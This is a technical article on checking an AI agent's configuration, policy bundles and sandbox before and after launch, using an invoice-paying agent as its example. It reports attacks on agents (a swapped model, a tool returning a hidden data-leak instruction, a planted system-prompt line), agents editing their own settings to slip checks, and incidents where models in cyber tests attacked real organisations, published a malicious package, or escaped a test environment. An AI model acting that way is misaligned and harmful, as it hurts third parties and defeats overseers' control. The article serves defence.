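| An environment variable sets the cap to 200 dollars | Yes | No | No |
| An environment variable sets the cap to 20 dollars | Yes | No | Yes |
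| Someone edits the file to set the cap to 20 dollars | No | No | Yes |
| Someone adds a comment to the file | No | Yes | Yes |

Both tests of the live settings catch the 200-dollar variable. Only the equality test rejects the 20-dollar caps, which change the hash but restrict the agent further. Equality is the right test if the firm wants every machine to be identical, but it would block legitimate starts if the firm wants each office to be able to tighten the rules.

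Conformance takes more work because someone has to define what "stricter" means for each setting. A lower value is stricter for a spending cap but looser for the number of required approvers. Many programs use 0 or -1 to mean "no limit", so a check that only tests whether the live cap is at most 50 would accept an agent with no cap. The comparison can also go wrong if the floor is in dollars and the runtime counts cents.

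For some settings, the same change can be stricter or looser depending on what else the runtime does. Suppose the runtime waits ten minutes for someone to approve a deletion, and an administrator shortens the wait to one minute. The change is stricter if the runtime refuses the deletion when nobody answers, and looser if it goes ahead. To classify the change, the check must therefore also cover what the runtime does when the wait ends.

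A live configuration can also conform to the bundle and still leave the agent unable to do its job. If a local setting removed both permitted hosts, the check would pass, but the invoice agent couldn't file anything.

### Combining several bundles

A runtime may load several signed bundles, and one could allow what another forbids. Microsoft's answer is a rule called deny-union. The loader collects the prohibitions from every bundle, including dependencies, before it considers what any bundle allows:

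```
denied  = denied by A ∪ denied by B ∪ ...
allowed = (allowed by A ∪ allowed by B ∪ ...) − denied
```

The loader rejects the whole set of bundles if any bundle would remove a prohibition set by another, lower its priority or narrow its scope. It reads the bundles in the order listed in the lockfile and rejects circular dependencies, so the same set always produces the same policy.

Suppose the firm's bundle denies access to every host except `invoices.example.com` and `ledger.example.com`, and a community group's text filter then allows `filters.example.org`. The firm's prohibition takes precedence, so the agent can't contact that host.

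If the firm had written the same rule as a list of two allowed hosts and relied on the runtime to block everything else by default, the group's rule could have added a third host, because deny-union protects only explicit prohibitions. The operator can prevent this in `trust.yaml` by not allowing the group to affect network access, but a floor bundle should still state its prohibitions explicitly.

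Spending caps also need their own rule. Microsoft classifies spending limits and approval requirements separately from deny rules, and the proposal doesn't give a formula for combining two caps. The natural extension would be to use the lowest cap and require approval if any bundle requires it.

Deny-union applies to signed bundles, so it doesn't stop an environment variable from weakening the combined policy afterwards. The conformance test has to run after the loader combines the bundles and the runtime applies its local settings.

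### Unknown fields

A spelling mistake can make both the approved and the live configuration wrong. Suppose the firm signs a file that contains `max_spned: 50`. A parser that ignores unrecognised names will drop the line, and the policy will have no spending cap. The live configuration won't have one either, so the equality test will pass.

Refusing unknown fields prevents this. OpenClaw refuses them at start-up, according to a tutorial by the hosting company LumaDock. NemoClaw's policy file format is also strict. When ericksoa tried to put the default overrides in a new section of the policy, the format didn't allow it, so the list of changeable settings had to move into the program's code.

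The same rule should apply to the live settings. For example, a new release of the invoice agent's runtime might add `auto_approve_after: 30`, which approves any deletion request that nobody has answered within 30 seconds. If a checking program written for the previous release skipped this unfamiliar setting, it would wrongly report that deletions still needed a person's approval. The check should fail until someone has decided how the new setting relates to the floor.

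### When a program can decide conformance

A few lines of code can compare two short lists of hosts or two numbers. Rules with conditions are harder to compare, because a check can't try every possible request. With some policy languages, the check can compare these rules by logical proof instead.

Cedar, the language that agentkernel uses, is one of them. Cedar policies can't contain loops or call outside code, so a tool can translate them into logical formulas. It can then give the formulas to a solver, a program that looks for values that would make a formula true. The invoice agent's floor might include this Cedar rule:

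```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.total_after_payment > 50 };
```

Suppose the live policy contains a looser rule:

```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.total_after_payment <= 200 };
```

The solver then looks for a payment that the live policy permits and the floor forbids:

```
total_after_payment <= 200  and  total_after_payment > 50
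```

A total of 51 dollars satisfies both conditions, so the live policy fails, and the check can show the administrator that payment as an example. If the live limit were 20 dollars, the solver would prove that no total could satisfy both conditions. Testing a few samples is less reliable, because totals of 10 and 500 dollars would give the same results under both the 50-dollar and the 200-dollar limit.

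This kind of analysis needs the complete policy, a description of the types of data it can receive, and a restricted policy language. Open Policy Agent rules, for example, can fetch data from a web server during evaluation, and the policy text alone doesn't show what the server will return. For policies written as ordinary Python programs, no general method can decide every case. In these situations, a check can instead require an exact match with a policy that someone has reviewed.

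A solver also does not check the inputs to the policy. The rule above works only if the runtime calculates `total_after_payment` correctly. If the runtime reset the total whenever the agent restarted, the agent could spend 50 dollars after every restart, and each payment would still satisfy the rule.

Action names can also be misleading. Suppose the floor forbids the tool `delete_file` without approval, and the live policy permits `run_shell`, which runs any command. The live policy passes a comparison of names because the forbidden and permitted sets have no action in common, but the agent can still delete files with a shell command. To detect this conflict, the check needs a description of what each tool can do, or the floor has to forbid `run_shell` as well.

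### Comparing models, tools and prompts

The model, the tools' code and the system prompt can't usefully be ranked by strictness. Changing one word in a prompt could make an agent more or less cautious, and there is no simple rule for predicting which. The practical test for these items is whether the live value equals an approved one, and a firm can approve several values for each item.

Nguyen and Husain tested this approach in Agent Trust Infrastructure, which compares the model, one tool and the system prompt with the bundle just before the first model call. A mismatch stops the request. The larger system also checks the sender's identity and certificate.

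Nguyen and Husain simulated universities in which each office, such as admissions or financial aid, had an agent. In one attack, they secretly ran the registrar's agent on a different model. In another, they replaced a web-search tool with a version that returned false content and an instruction to leak data. In a third, they added a hidden instruction to the agent's own system prompt. They planned 75 trials per attack, testing five wordings on five agent models three times each. Framework errors reduced the number of unprotected trials of the system-prompt attack to 67. A panel of five language models judged whether each attack had been stopped.

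Without the comparison, the substituted model went undetected because it did the registrar's ordinary work. Some agents refused to follow the altered prompt or tool, but this depended on the model. Adding the comparison raised the average share of attacks stopped, across all 14 types in the study, from 61 to 76 percent. The complete system stopped 84 percent, compared with 43 percent with all defences off.

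These averages have limitations. For the altered prompt, Nguyen and Husain ran only the unprotected case and the case with the comparison, and inferred the other values from how the checks work. Results for attacks that no defence targeted also moved by 10 to 25 points between runs, and the altered tool's 19-point improvement is within that range. Four of the five judges were also among the agent models tested, so a model could judge its own work. The better reason to expect the comparison to work is that ordinary code performs it and gives the same result whatever the agent's model does.

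Comparing the model and the tool took about 0.2 microseconds, excluding the prompt hash. Normal tasks succeeded in 91 percent of trials without the defences and 92 percent with the whole system. The comparison ran only once, when a request entered the simulated federation. If the first agent then passed work to an agent in another office, the program didn't check the second agent's model or prompt.

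Nguyen and Husain acknowledged that signing these in-process results would have added nothing. Their released software package, by contrast, lets one organization check an agent that another runs, and the agent's host sends a signed report. The experimental results come from the simulation, not this package.

### Declared and enforced settings

The merged configuration lists the settings the runtime is supposed to apply. Whether it can apply them may depend on the machine.

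NemoClaw restricts the agent's access to files partly through Landlock, a security feature of the Linux kernel. In the default mode, which NVIDIA describes as "best effort", NemoClaw applies the Landlock rules if the kernel supports them. On kernels older than 5.13, it silently skips them and relies on how the container mounts folders, which gives less precise control. Two machines could therefore have the same signed policy and the same merged settings but give the agent different access to files.

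Several other protections in NemoClaw also depend on the environment:

| Protection | Condition that prevents it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| File rules in Landlock | The kernel doesn't support Landlock | NemoClaw silently skips the rules |
| Removal of dangerous system privileges | The program `capsh` is missing or lacks permission | NemoClaw logs a warning and keeps the default privileges |
| Limit of 512 processes | The container system blocks the change | NemoClaw logs a warning and continues without its limit |
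| Separate user account for the gateway | The sandbox doesn't start as the root user | The gateway and the agent lose this separation |

The last protection can conflict with another one. OpenShell sets a flag that stops programs in the sandbox from gaining new privileges, which also prevents the start-up script from switching to the gateway's separate user account. NVIDIA warns that if the gateway and the agent share an account, the agent can stop the gateway and restart it with altered settings. A check that assumed both protections were active would therefore be wrong.

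A check can first query the kernel for Landlock support, but support doesn't show that NemoClaw applied the rules to this agent. A more direct test is to try to open a harmless file that the rules forbid, from inside the sandbox and under the agent's user account. Ordinary file permissions must allow access to the file, because otherwise they could cause the refusal even if Landlock isn't active.

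### Probing the environment

A probe is a test that tries an action, or has the enforcement point evaluate one, and compares the result with the policy. Probes are especially useful for checking facts that no settings file fully controls, such as whether a machine can reach the internet.

Anthropic found a serious mismatch of this kind in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into fictional systems and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorized access to real systems, affecting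 three organizations in total.

In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. When the model couldn't reach the simulated target, it found the real company and attacked it. In another run, a model published a malicious Python package on PyPI, and the package ran on 15 real systems. The models mostly assumed that what they found was part of the exercise, as the prompt had led them to expect.

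A hash of the prompt wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the prompt contained the text that Anthropic intended, including a false statement about the network. Comparing the prompt with an approved copy can show that nobody has altered it, but checking whether it describes the network accurately requires testing the network.

Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. They include real-time monitoring, closer review of the logs, and careful validation of all internet access paths before the tests. This doesn't establish that a start-up check would have prevented the incidents, because the check would have had to test an open path and its result would have had to stop the run.

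The check should test every network route the agent could use, over both IPv4 and IPv6, rather than a single web address. A machine might block direct connections but allow them through a proxy, or block the web but allow access to a package registry.

The probe also has to use the same program as the agent and run inside the sandbox. OpenShell can restrict a host to particular programs, which it identifies by their location and a hash of their contents. NVIDIA explains that under one of NemoClaw's standard policies, only `git` can reach `github.com`. A probe that used the download tool `curl` would fail to connect, while an agent using `git` would get through. A probe that ran outside the sandbox could report a blocked host as reachable or a reachable host as blocked.

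A failed connection may not mean the sandbox blocked it, since the other server might be offline. For the invoice agent, the check could contact a test server that the firm runs, first from an unrestricted machine and then from the sandbox. If only the sandbox fails to connect, the block is probably working. The check should also confirm that the agent can reach the invoice and ledger hosts, because a sandbox with no working network would pass every test of forbidden hosts.

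Some rules are unsafe to test with real actions. The firm wouldn't want to spend 51 dollars to test a 50-dollar cap or delete a real invoice to test the approval rule. It can use a dummy invoice and a test payment service, provided that they go through the same enforcement point as real ones. If the test service bypasses the component that enforces the cap, the result is weak evidence about real payments.

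A probe also can't find a route that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic contrasts its incidents with one that OpenAI disclosed in the same month, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability. Claude used a connection that was already open, which a probe could in principle have found. An ordinary connection test before OpenAI's run might well have indicated that the environment was closed.

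## Refusing to start, recovering and checking again

The comparison protects the agent only if the runtime performs it before starting the agent and then uses the settings it compared. Otherwise, the agent could make a payment before the check finishes, or the network proxy could load its rules from a file the runtime didn't check.

### The launch sequence

A launch that avoids both problems could look like this:

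```
input   = read_once(bundle, trust.yaml, lockfile, settings, environment)
policy  = verify(input)                      # signature, hashes, version
live    = combine(defaults, policy, input)   # everything that can set a value
compare(live, policy)                        # equality or conformance
lock(live)                                   # later changes need the same checks
gateway = start_enforcement_point(live)
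confirm(gateway, live)                       # loaded settings, then probes
start_agent(live)
```

Each function stops the launch if it fails or can't finish, so the runtime reaches the last line only if everything before it succeeded.

When the settings are locked, the agent can't write to them, and anyone else can change them only with a command that repeats the comparison.

The enforcement point starts before the agent because the invoice agent could send a payment in even a few seconds without it. The sandbox should also have no route to the network except through the proxy, so that if the proxy crashes while the agent is running, the agent loses its connection rather than gaining unrestricted access.

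The confirmation step is easy to leave out, but it is needed because a gateway can ignore the settings the launcher sends, as ericksoa's first patch to NemoClaw showed. The gateway should report a hash of the rules it holds in memory, and the launcher should compare it with its own hash. Probes then test whether the gateway applies the rules.

NemoClaw does part of this when it restarts a gateway. According to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Base for Lifecycle and Shields Control*, it reports success only after confirming that the process listening on the gateway's port is the replacement it just started, and that the process responds. These checks don't establish which rules the process loaded.

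### The gap between check and use

Suppose the launcher hashes `spending.yaml`, finds the approved cap of 50 dollars, and tells the runtime to load the file. The runtime opens the file again a few milliseconds later. If another program replaces the file in between, the launcher has checked a cap of 50 dollars and the runtime loads a cap of 500. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The difference in code is small:

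```
# unsafe: reads the file twice
require sha256(read("spending.yaml")) == expected
policy = parse(read("spending.yaml"))

# safe: reads the file once
data = read("spending.yaml")
require sha256(data) == expected
policy = parse(data)
```

Even a gap of a few milliseconds matters, because an attacker can swap the two files back and forth thousands of times a minute and needs to succeed only once. If the runtime parses the same bytes that it hashed, the attacker has nothing to swap. The in-memory loader that Microsoft proposes in ADR 0029 works this way.

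Reading the settings file only once is harder when several programs need it. The gateway, the agent and the start-up script may all be separate processes, and if the launcher gives each of them a file name, each will read the file again. The launcher can instead send them the verified bytes through a pipe. Passing them an open file is less safe because, although an attacker can't substitute another file under the same name, anyone with write permission can still change its contents.

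NemoClaw has to use the disk because OpenClaw reads its settings from a file. NVIDIA's helper programs try to make sure that the file they checked is the file they change. On Linux, a file name points to an inode, the record that identifies the actual file, and an attacker may be able to point the name at a different inode. The helpers open the trusted folder once and work from the open folder, so they don't have to follow the path again. They refuse symbolic links and files with unexpected owners. To change a setting, they write a new file, move it into place in a single step, and check that the inode now in place is the one they wrote. According to NVIDIA, the `config set` command also ties each change to a hash of the version it read, which should stop it from silently overwriting someone else's edit.

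These measures work better in one of NemoClaw's two arrangements. In the stronger one, the gateway's supervisor has root privileges, and the gateway and the agent have separate user accounts. During a restart, the supervisor temporarily seals the settings files so that nobody can edit them. In the other arrangement, OpenShell manages the sandbox, and the supervisor, gateway and agent share one account. The supervisor does not seal writable settings there, and NVIDIA acknowledges that time-of-check to time-of-use limits remain. The agent could in principle edit its settings after the restart check but before the new gateway reads them.

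Programs, like settings, can change between being checked and being used. Before NemoClaw adopts an installed OpenShell service on Linux, it queries systemd, the service manager, to find which program the service will run, and checks that program's version. It later has systemd reload its service definitions, and the reload could change which program the service runs. NVIDIA's *Architecture Details* says that NemoClaw then checks the version again before it stops or restarts anything.

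### NemoClaw's configuration hash

NemoClaw's sandbox image includes a SHA-256 hash of OpenClaw's settings file, stored in a file named `.config-hash`. By default, NemoClaw starts even if the settings file doesn't match the hash.

Whether a hash mismatch stops the launch depends largely on who owns the files. The agent runs under an account called `sandbox`, which by default also owns the settings folder, the settings file and the hash. NVIDIA chose this so that the agent can manage its own settings and install add-ons. An agent that can edit the settings can also write a new hash to match, so a match would prove very little. NVIDIA says that the hash in this state is not a tamper-proof trust anchor, and that start-up therefore does not fail closed on it. If root owns the hash and it is read-only, start-up enforces it and refuses to launch on a mismatch. NVIDIA's *Understand Filesystem Controls*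 later repeated this rule.

NVIDIA's reasoning is sound for deliberate tampering. An enforced hash would still catch accidental drift, such as an edit by an administrator who doesn't know the hash exists. But it would also block every legitimate change the agent made to its own settings without updating the hash. A warning in the log would have been a reasonable compromise.

The default has serious consequences. NVIDIA warns that an agent with a writable settings folder can redirect its model requests to an attacker-controlled server. The attacker could then read every invoice the invoice agent handles and choose its every action. The network rules would still apply to those requests, but the edited file wouldn't stop the next start-up.

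An operator could easily miss that the hash check applies only when the settings are locked. The same NVIDIA guide advises locking the settings of always-on assistants that handle sensitive work. Yet its suggested profile for always-on assistants, "Locked-Down (Default)", keeps all the defaults, which leave the settings writable. Elsewhere the guide says that start-up verifies the device authentication setting by hash, without repeating that the settings must be locked.

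Operators lock the settings by running `nemoclaw <name> shields up` from the host. The command has to protect the folder as well as the files, because on Linux whoever owns a folder can normally delete a file inside it and create another with the same name, even if root owns the original. If the start-up check enforced the hash only when root owned the hash file, an agent that owned the folder could replace that file with its own and switch the check off. NemoClaw keeps a record of the expected locked state on the host, outside the sandbox, and compares ownership, permissions and hashes with it before reporting that the settings are locked. The setting that determines whether a start-up check is enforced should likewise be stored somewhere the agent can't write.

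### NemoClaw's blueprint digest

NemoClaw creates each sandbox from a blueprint, a versioned package that defines the sandbox's image, policies and model settings. *Which Open-Source Runtime Uses Digest-Verified Blueprints for Tamper-Proof Agent Configurations* (2026), an NVIDIA promotional page from April, claims that NemoClaw checks the blueprint's digest, or hash, on every launch, and that if the digest doesn't match, the launch fails before NemoClaw creates any part of the sandbox. NVIDIA repeated the claim in June in a second promotional page, *How can I guarantee the container image running my AI agent hasn't* (2026), and concluded that silently replacing the image was "impossible".

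NemoClaw's pull request 156, from March 2026, reportedly described something different: if the expected digest was empty, NemoClaw skipped the verification. A fault like this takes only one careless condition. The following is an illustration, not NVIDIA's code:

```
if expected and digest(blueprint) != expected:
    refuse()
```

Many programming languages treat an empty value as false. With no expected digest, the condition is false and the launch continues. A release that left the field blank would have no protection, and neither would a machine on which an attacker had deleted the value. Nobody would see an error in either case. The safe version treats a missing value as a failure:

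```
if not expected or digest(blueprint) != expected:
    refuse()
```

The pull request's author reportedly added later that the project no longer contained the verification code, which would mean the fault was removed along with the check.

NVIDIA's technical documentation is inconsistent about digest verification. *Architecture*, which was current in May 2026, lists the contents of one source folder twice. Only one list includes `verify.ts`, a file for digest verification, and the two lists share just one file. The more recent *Architecture Details* keeps a version of the list without `verify.ts` but still describes a digest check during launch. The promotional page from April calls the blueprint a Python artifact, whereas both architecture pages describe a YAML package that TypeScript code applies, so the promotional page may describe an earlier design.

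NVIDIA most likely rewrote the launch code, dropped `verify.ts` and left its description of the launch unchanged. A list of files can't prove this, since the check could have moved into another file, so the conflict between the reported removal and NVIDIA's claims is unresolved. A firm that relies on the check can test its own installation with two launches that should both fail: the first with one byte of the blueprint changed, and the second with that byte restored and the expected digest blank.

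According to the recent documentation, NemoClaw's standard set-up selects a sandbox image that nobody can change without changing its identifier, and stops if the release information is incomplete or inconsistent. These checks would catch a substituted image, but not necessarily an altered network policy in the blueprint.

### What to do when a check fails

A check can fail because the evidence is bad, as with a wrong signature, or because it is missing, as when the policy server is unreachable. Waiting won't fix a wrong signature, but the server may be working again in an hour. A runtime that fails closed refuses to start in both cases, which is safe but sometimes more disruptive than necessary.

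When NemoClaw starts the OpenShell gateway on Linux, it tries to recover from some failures and stops on others. If the installed service fails to start or doesn't respond, NemoClaw prints the command for reading the service's log and tries to run a standalone gateway. If the service comes from an untrusted location or has an unsupported version, NemoClaw stops. It also stops if it can't determine what went wrong.

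**Refusing to start** is the simplest response. If the firm's policy server is down from 8 until 10 in the morning and the invoice agent tries to start at 9, it misses an hour of work. If a thousand agents depend on that server, every one that tries to start in those two hours fails, while those that started at 7 keep running. During standard set-up, NemoClaw likewise stops if the image registry is unavailable, rather than building an image locally.

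Refusing to start is less disruptive when an earlier version is still running. During a gateway restart, NemoClaw checks the new settings first. If it finds an invalid file or a mismatch with a locked hash, it refuses the restart, and the old gateway continues to serve the agent while the operator investigates the error.

**The last known good bundle** lets the agent start during an outage. The runtime keeps a copy of the most recent bundle that passed every check and uses that copy when it can't fetch a new bundle. Open Policy Agent has an option, off by default, to save each bundle it activates to disk and load the saved copy at start-up if it can't reach the server.

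The agent then runs under old rules for as long as the outage lasts. An attacker who can block the connection can prolong the outage and keep a withdrawn policy in force. The saved copy needs a time limit, after which the runtime refuses to start. A three-day limit would let the invoice agent start during a weekend outage, but would also give an attacker up to three days with the old policy. The runtime should verify the saved copy at each start, since someone could have edited it on disk.

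A new machine has no saved copy. In that case, OpenAI's Codex continued without its remote requirements. Claude Code, at least in spring 2026, also started without its centrally managed settings if the fetch failed on a first launch. Administrators could make Claude Code exit instead by turning on `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, but this setting can take effect only on a machine that has already received it.

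**Starting with fewer powers** keeps part of the service available. The invoice agent could read new invoices and prepare entries for the ledger, but not pay or delete anything until the full policy passed. This takes more preparation than the other responses, because somebody has to write and test the reduced policy in advance. They also have to store it where the failed check can't affect it, perhaps inside the runtime's own signed image. The reduced policy works only if the enforcement point is sound. If the network proxy failed, the runtime can't enforce reduced network permissions.

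NemoClaw uses this response for individual requests. When an operator has disabled web search, NemoClaw checks each prompt to determine which tools the agent may use. If the prompt is too long or complex to classify, the agent answers that turn without tools.

**An emergency override** lets a named person start the agent despite the failure. Microsoft's proposal is unclear about whether to allow one. It forbids "warn and continue" after any failed step, but keeps some checks for the build stage only, because operators need flexibility in an emergency. It defines no override command, and the emergency action it describes, local revocation, makes the policy stricter.

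An override should expire, and it should record who used it, why, and the hash of the configuration it allowed. NemoClaw's `shields down --timeout` command is a useful model for the expiry because it unlocks the settings for a set time and then restores the restrictions. If a change is still in progress when the time runs out, NemoClaw can stop that process and lock the settings again. The agent stays unavailable until someone with authority can be reached, which could take five minutes on a Tuesday afternoon or all night on a Sunday. If staff use the override every week, the check has effectively become optional.

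| Response | Cost to availability | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No work until someone fixes the fault | Operators may disable a check that often stops work |
| Use the last good bundle | None until the saved copy reaches its limit | The agent follows withdrawn rules |
| Start with fewer powers | Some tasks wait | The reduced policy is wrong or nothing enforces it |
| Emergency override | The wait for an authorized person | People use it routinely |

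For an agent that spends money, it would be sensible to refuse to start if the evidence is bad, use a recent saved bundle if the server is unreachable, and require an override for any other failure.

### Changes after launch

A configuration can change after it passes the check. NemoClaw fixes some settings when it creates the sandbox, including the Landlock file rules and the limits on processes, and these change only when someone recreates the sandbox. But an operator can replace the network rules while the agent works, and the new rules apply from the next request.

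NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* describes a ready-made group of rules that lets every program in the sandbox connect to almost any address on ports 80 and 443, with no inspection of the traffic. If an operator applied these rules to the invoice agent's sandbox after the start-up check had passed, without restarting anything, the rule limiting the agent to two hosts would have almost no effect.

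The runtime can repeat the comparison whenever someone requests a change. NemoClaw does this in one narrow case, when someone adds its group of rules for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. Before applying the group, which loosens an existing rule for the same registry, NemoClaw compares that rule with the version NVIDIA reviewed and refuses the change if they differ. An enforcement point could similarly test the new rules against the floor bundle at every reload and keep the old ones if the test fails.

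OpenShell saves each operator approval as a new revision of the policy, so approvals survive restarts and the firm has to decide which version counts as the reference. If the next start-up check compares the live rules with the latest revision, they will match, which in effect makes the approval part of the approved policy. If it compares them with the signed bundle, it will find the extra host and the runtime will refuse to start. The firm then has to remove the host or sign a bundle that includes it. Checking against the signed bundle is stricter and will annoy operators who approve hosts often. An expiry date on each approval would help, because most one-off requests don't need a permanent rule.

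The hashes that OpenShell uses to identify programs need a reference too. OpenShell computes each one the first time the program connects, and does the same for the programs that launched it. If someone replaces `git` while the sandbox is running, the hash changes and OpenShell blocks the request.

OpenShell records a program's hash at its first connection, so it can detect a replacement made after that point but not before. If an attacker alters `git` at 9:00 and the agent first uses it at 9:05, OpenShell records the altered program's hash and accepts it from then on. NemoClaw reduces the risk by making the system folders read-only and identifying its standard image by hash. A firm that builds its own image doesn't get the protection of the image hash, but it could list each program's expected hash in the signed bundle. OpenShell would then have an approved value to compare with at the first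 connection.

### How long drift can last

Some changes bypass every command that could check them, so Microsoft recommends running `agt policies verify --strict` on a schedule. If the result no longer agrees with the lockfile, the deployment can raise an alarm or quarantine itself. The proposal doesn't specify the interval between runs, which determines how long a problem can go undetected.

The worst case is a setting that changes immediately after a check has read it. The next check begins one interval later, and the agent continues until that check has finished and someone or something has stopped it:

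```
longest exposure = T + d + r

T = time from the start of one check to the start of the next
d = time a check takes to report a mismatch
r = time from the report to stopping the agent
```

Suppose the runtime checks the invoice agent's configuration every hour, a check takes 2 minutes, and stopping the agent takes another 10. The longest exposure is 72 minutes. If someone removed the approval rule and the agent deleted 10 invoices an hour, it could delete 12 without approval in that time. With a daily check, the longest exposure would be 24 hours and 12 minutes, enough for 242 deletions. If the runtime checks only at start-up and runs for a month, the interval between checks, `T`, is a month.

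If the scheduler misses `m` checks in a row, the longest exposure rises to `(m + 1)T + d + r`. Two missed hourly checks would raise it from 72 minutes to 192. The firm should therefore treat a missing result as an alarm too.

The formula gives the longest delay for a change that is still in place at the next check. A change that someone reverses sooner may never be detected. If an operator removes the approval rule at 10:05 and restores it at 10:50, checks at 10:00 and 11:00 will both pass. Hourly checks have an `L/60` chance of catching a change that starts at a random moment and lasts `L` minutes, so they have a 25 percent chance of catching a 15-minute change. Checking more often helps, and so does checking the history of changes as well as the current settings. OpenShell's saved revisions could serve as that history for the network rules.

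Someone who knows the schedule can make a 45-minute change straight after each hourly check and always avoid the next one. Unpredictable timing removes that certainty. If the checks occur at random with an average gap of 60 minutes, the chance that at least one falls within the 45 minutes is:

```
1 - e^(-45/60) = 0.53
```

A purely random schedule has no maximum gap between checks, so it should have an upper limit. Neither schedule helps against an attacker who controls the checking program.

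Scheduled checks can also reduce availability, since a failed check can interrupt a task. If the invoice agent has paid a supplier but not yet recorded the payment, stopping it immediately could lead to a second payment later. After a minor mismatch, it would be better to block new payments and deletions, let the agent record the payment it has already made, and then stop it. If the mismatch suggests that someone else controls the agent, stopping it immediately is better, even if that leaves the ledger incomplete.

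### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Even if the settings never change, a start-up check can't settle every rule, because some depend on what the agent does later. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a conceptual paper from March 2026 with the subtitle "Policies on Paths", provides a way to tell which ones. It treats each rule as a function:

```
π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1
```

`A` is the agent and the details in its registration. `P` is the path, meaning the steps the agent has taken so far in the task. `s*` is the action it proposes to take next, and `Σ` is a record shared by all of the organization's agents. The result is the probability that the proposed action would break the rule. If a rule needs only `A`, the runtime can evaluate it before the task starts. The paper applies this to eight example rules:

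| Rule | What it depends on | Before the task? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's definition matches its registered hash | Agent | Yes |
| The agent has a documented purpose, owner and risk level | Agent | Yes |
| The agent runs only at permitted times | Agent | Yes |
| A check for personal data comes before any use of it | Path, next action | No |
| A person approves external actions by a high-risk agent | Agent, path, next action | No |
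| The agent doesn't send sensitive data outside | Path, next action, shared record | No |
| The agent doesn't combine data from both sides of an information barrier | All four | No |
| The task stays within a maximum number of steps | Path | No |

The runtime evaluates the three rules marked "Yes" once, at the start, so they add no work during the task, but their results can become outdated before the task ends. If the permitted hours end at 17:00 and the invoice agent starts a two-hour task at 16:55, the rule passes and the agent works until 18:55. The hash check on the agent's definition has the same weakness, because an agent that can run code could change its own prompt or tools a minute after the hash matched. The runtime needs to repeat both checks during long tasks.

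The invoice agent's rules divide similarly. Its list of two hosts doesn't depend on earlier steps, so the proxy can check each request by its destination alone. The 50-dollar cap depends on the path, because whether a 20-dollar payment is acceptable depends on how much the agent has already spent. The approval rule depends on whether a person has approved that deletion. A start-up check can confirm that the cap is 50 dollars and that every payment passes through the component that enforces it, but not whether the fourth payment of the day will exceed the cap.

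Not every rule in the paper gives a yes or a no. For sensitive data, each source has a sensitivity level, and the score for sending anything outside is the highest level the agent has touched divided by the maximum level. The step limit produces a score that rises steadily as the agent uses up its steps. The policy engine, the component that evaluates the rules, combines the scores as follows:

```
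v = 1 - (1 - π1)(1 - π2)...
```

Suppose the invoice agent has read data at level 2 of 4, has used 20 of its 100 permitted steps, and is about to send a message outside. Its two scores are 0.5 and 0.2, which combine to 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.6. The paper calls this the probability of at least one violation, but that is accurate only if the individual scores are real probabilities and the violations are independent. Using a fifth of the permitted steps doesn't obviously mean a 20 percent chance of breaking a rule. The number is more useful as a warning level, with a threshold above which the engine blocks the action or asks a person.

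That threshold and the sensitivity levels are both settings. If someone raised the maximum level from 4 to 8 and left the data's labels alone, the first score would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and the combined score from 0.6 to 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the engine would allow a message it had previously blocked. These numbers belong in the signed bundle, and the start-up check should compare them with the live values, as it does for any other setting.

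The engine can keep a short running record so that it doesn't have to reread the whole path before each action. The record might include the highest sensitivity level so far, the number of steps and whether a person has given approval. A restart mid-task can erase this record. The invoice agent might then resume with confidential data still in its working files, but the engine would have no record of the agent reading anything sensitive and would score sending that data outside as zero. The launch sequence should restore the record along with the settings. If it can't, the agent should begin a new task without the old files.

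## Recording start-up measurements in hardware

After a successful launch, the runtime's own log is the only evidence that the check ran. An attacker who later takes over the machine can delete or replace that log. A TPM can hold a record that software can add to but can't rewrite, and can sign the record so that a remote party can verify it.

### From the firmware to the live configuration

The record comes from measured boot, in which each stage hashes the next and then starts it whatever the result. For the invoice agent, the chain would be:

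```
firmware        measures the bootloader
bootloader      measures the kernel
kernel          measures the agent runtime
agent runtime   measures the policy bundle, then the live configuration
```

Each stage has to measure the next one before handing over control, because a malicious kernel that was already running could supply a clean kernel image to be hashed in its place.

Nothing measures the code at the start of the chain. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the industry specification for TPMs, places this code in the first instructions the processor runs after a reset. The specification calls it a root of trust because nobody can detect it misbehaving.

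*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a similar chain and notes that the kernel can then measure an application, such as an agent runtime. It adds that the bootloader must not be able to change what the firmware recorded about it.

Other software has to take each measurement and send it to the TPM, so if the runtime never sends a hash of the live configuration, the TPM will have no record of it.

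### The extend operation

A TPM stores measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs), each of which holds a single hash. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register, which combines the old value with a new measurement:

```
PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)
```

`H` is a hash function, and `||` joins two values end to end. Suppose the invoice agent's start-up uses one register, which begins at zero, and records three measurements:

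```
r = H(agent runtime)
b = H(policy bundle)
c = H(live configuration)

P0 = 0
P1 = H(P0 || r)
P2 = H(P1 || b)
P3 = H(P2 || c)
```

If an environment variable raises the spending cap to 500 dollars, the last measurement is a different hash, `c'`, and the register's final value is `H(P2 || c')` instead of `P3`.

The order of the measurements also affects the result. Suppose the launcher records `g` when it starts the network gateway and `a` when it starts the agent. If the gateway starts first, as it should, the register goes from `P3` to `H(H(P3 || g) || a)`. If the agent starts first, the register ends at `H(H(P3 || a) || g)`, which shows that the agent ran for a time without its gateway.

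Later code can't erase an entry. Once the runtime has recorded `c'`, an attacker who wants the register to show `P3` has to find some `x` for which:

```
H(H(P2 || c') || x) = P3
```

With a sound hash function, nobody can find such an `x` in practice. Extending the register with the approved hash `c` doesn't help, because `c'` is still part of the calculation. Restarting the machine clears the register, but it also starts the chain again from the firmware.

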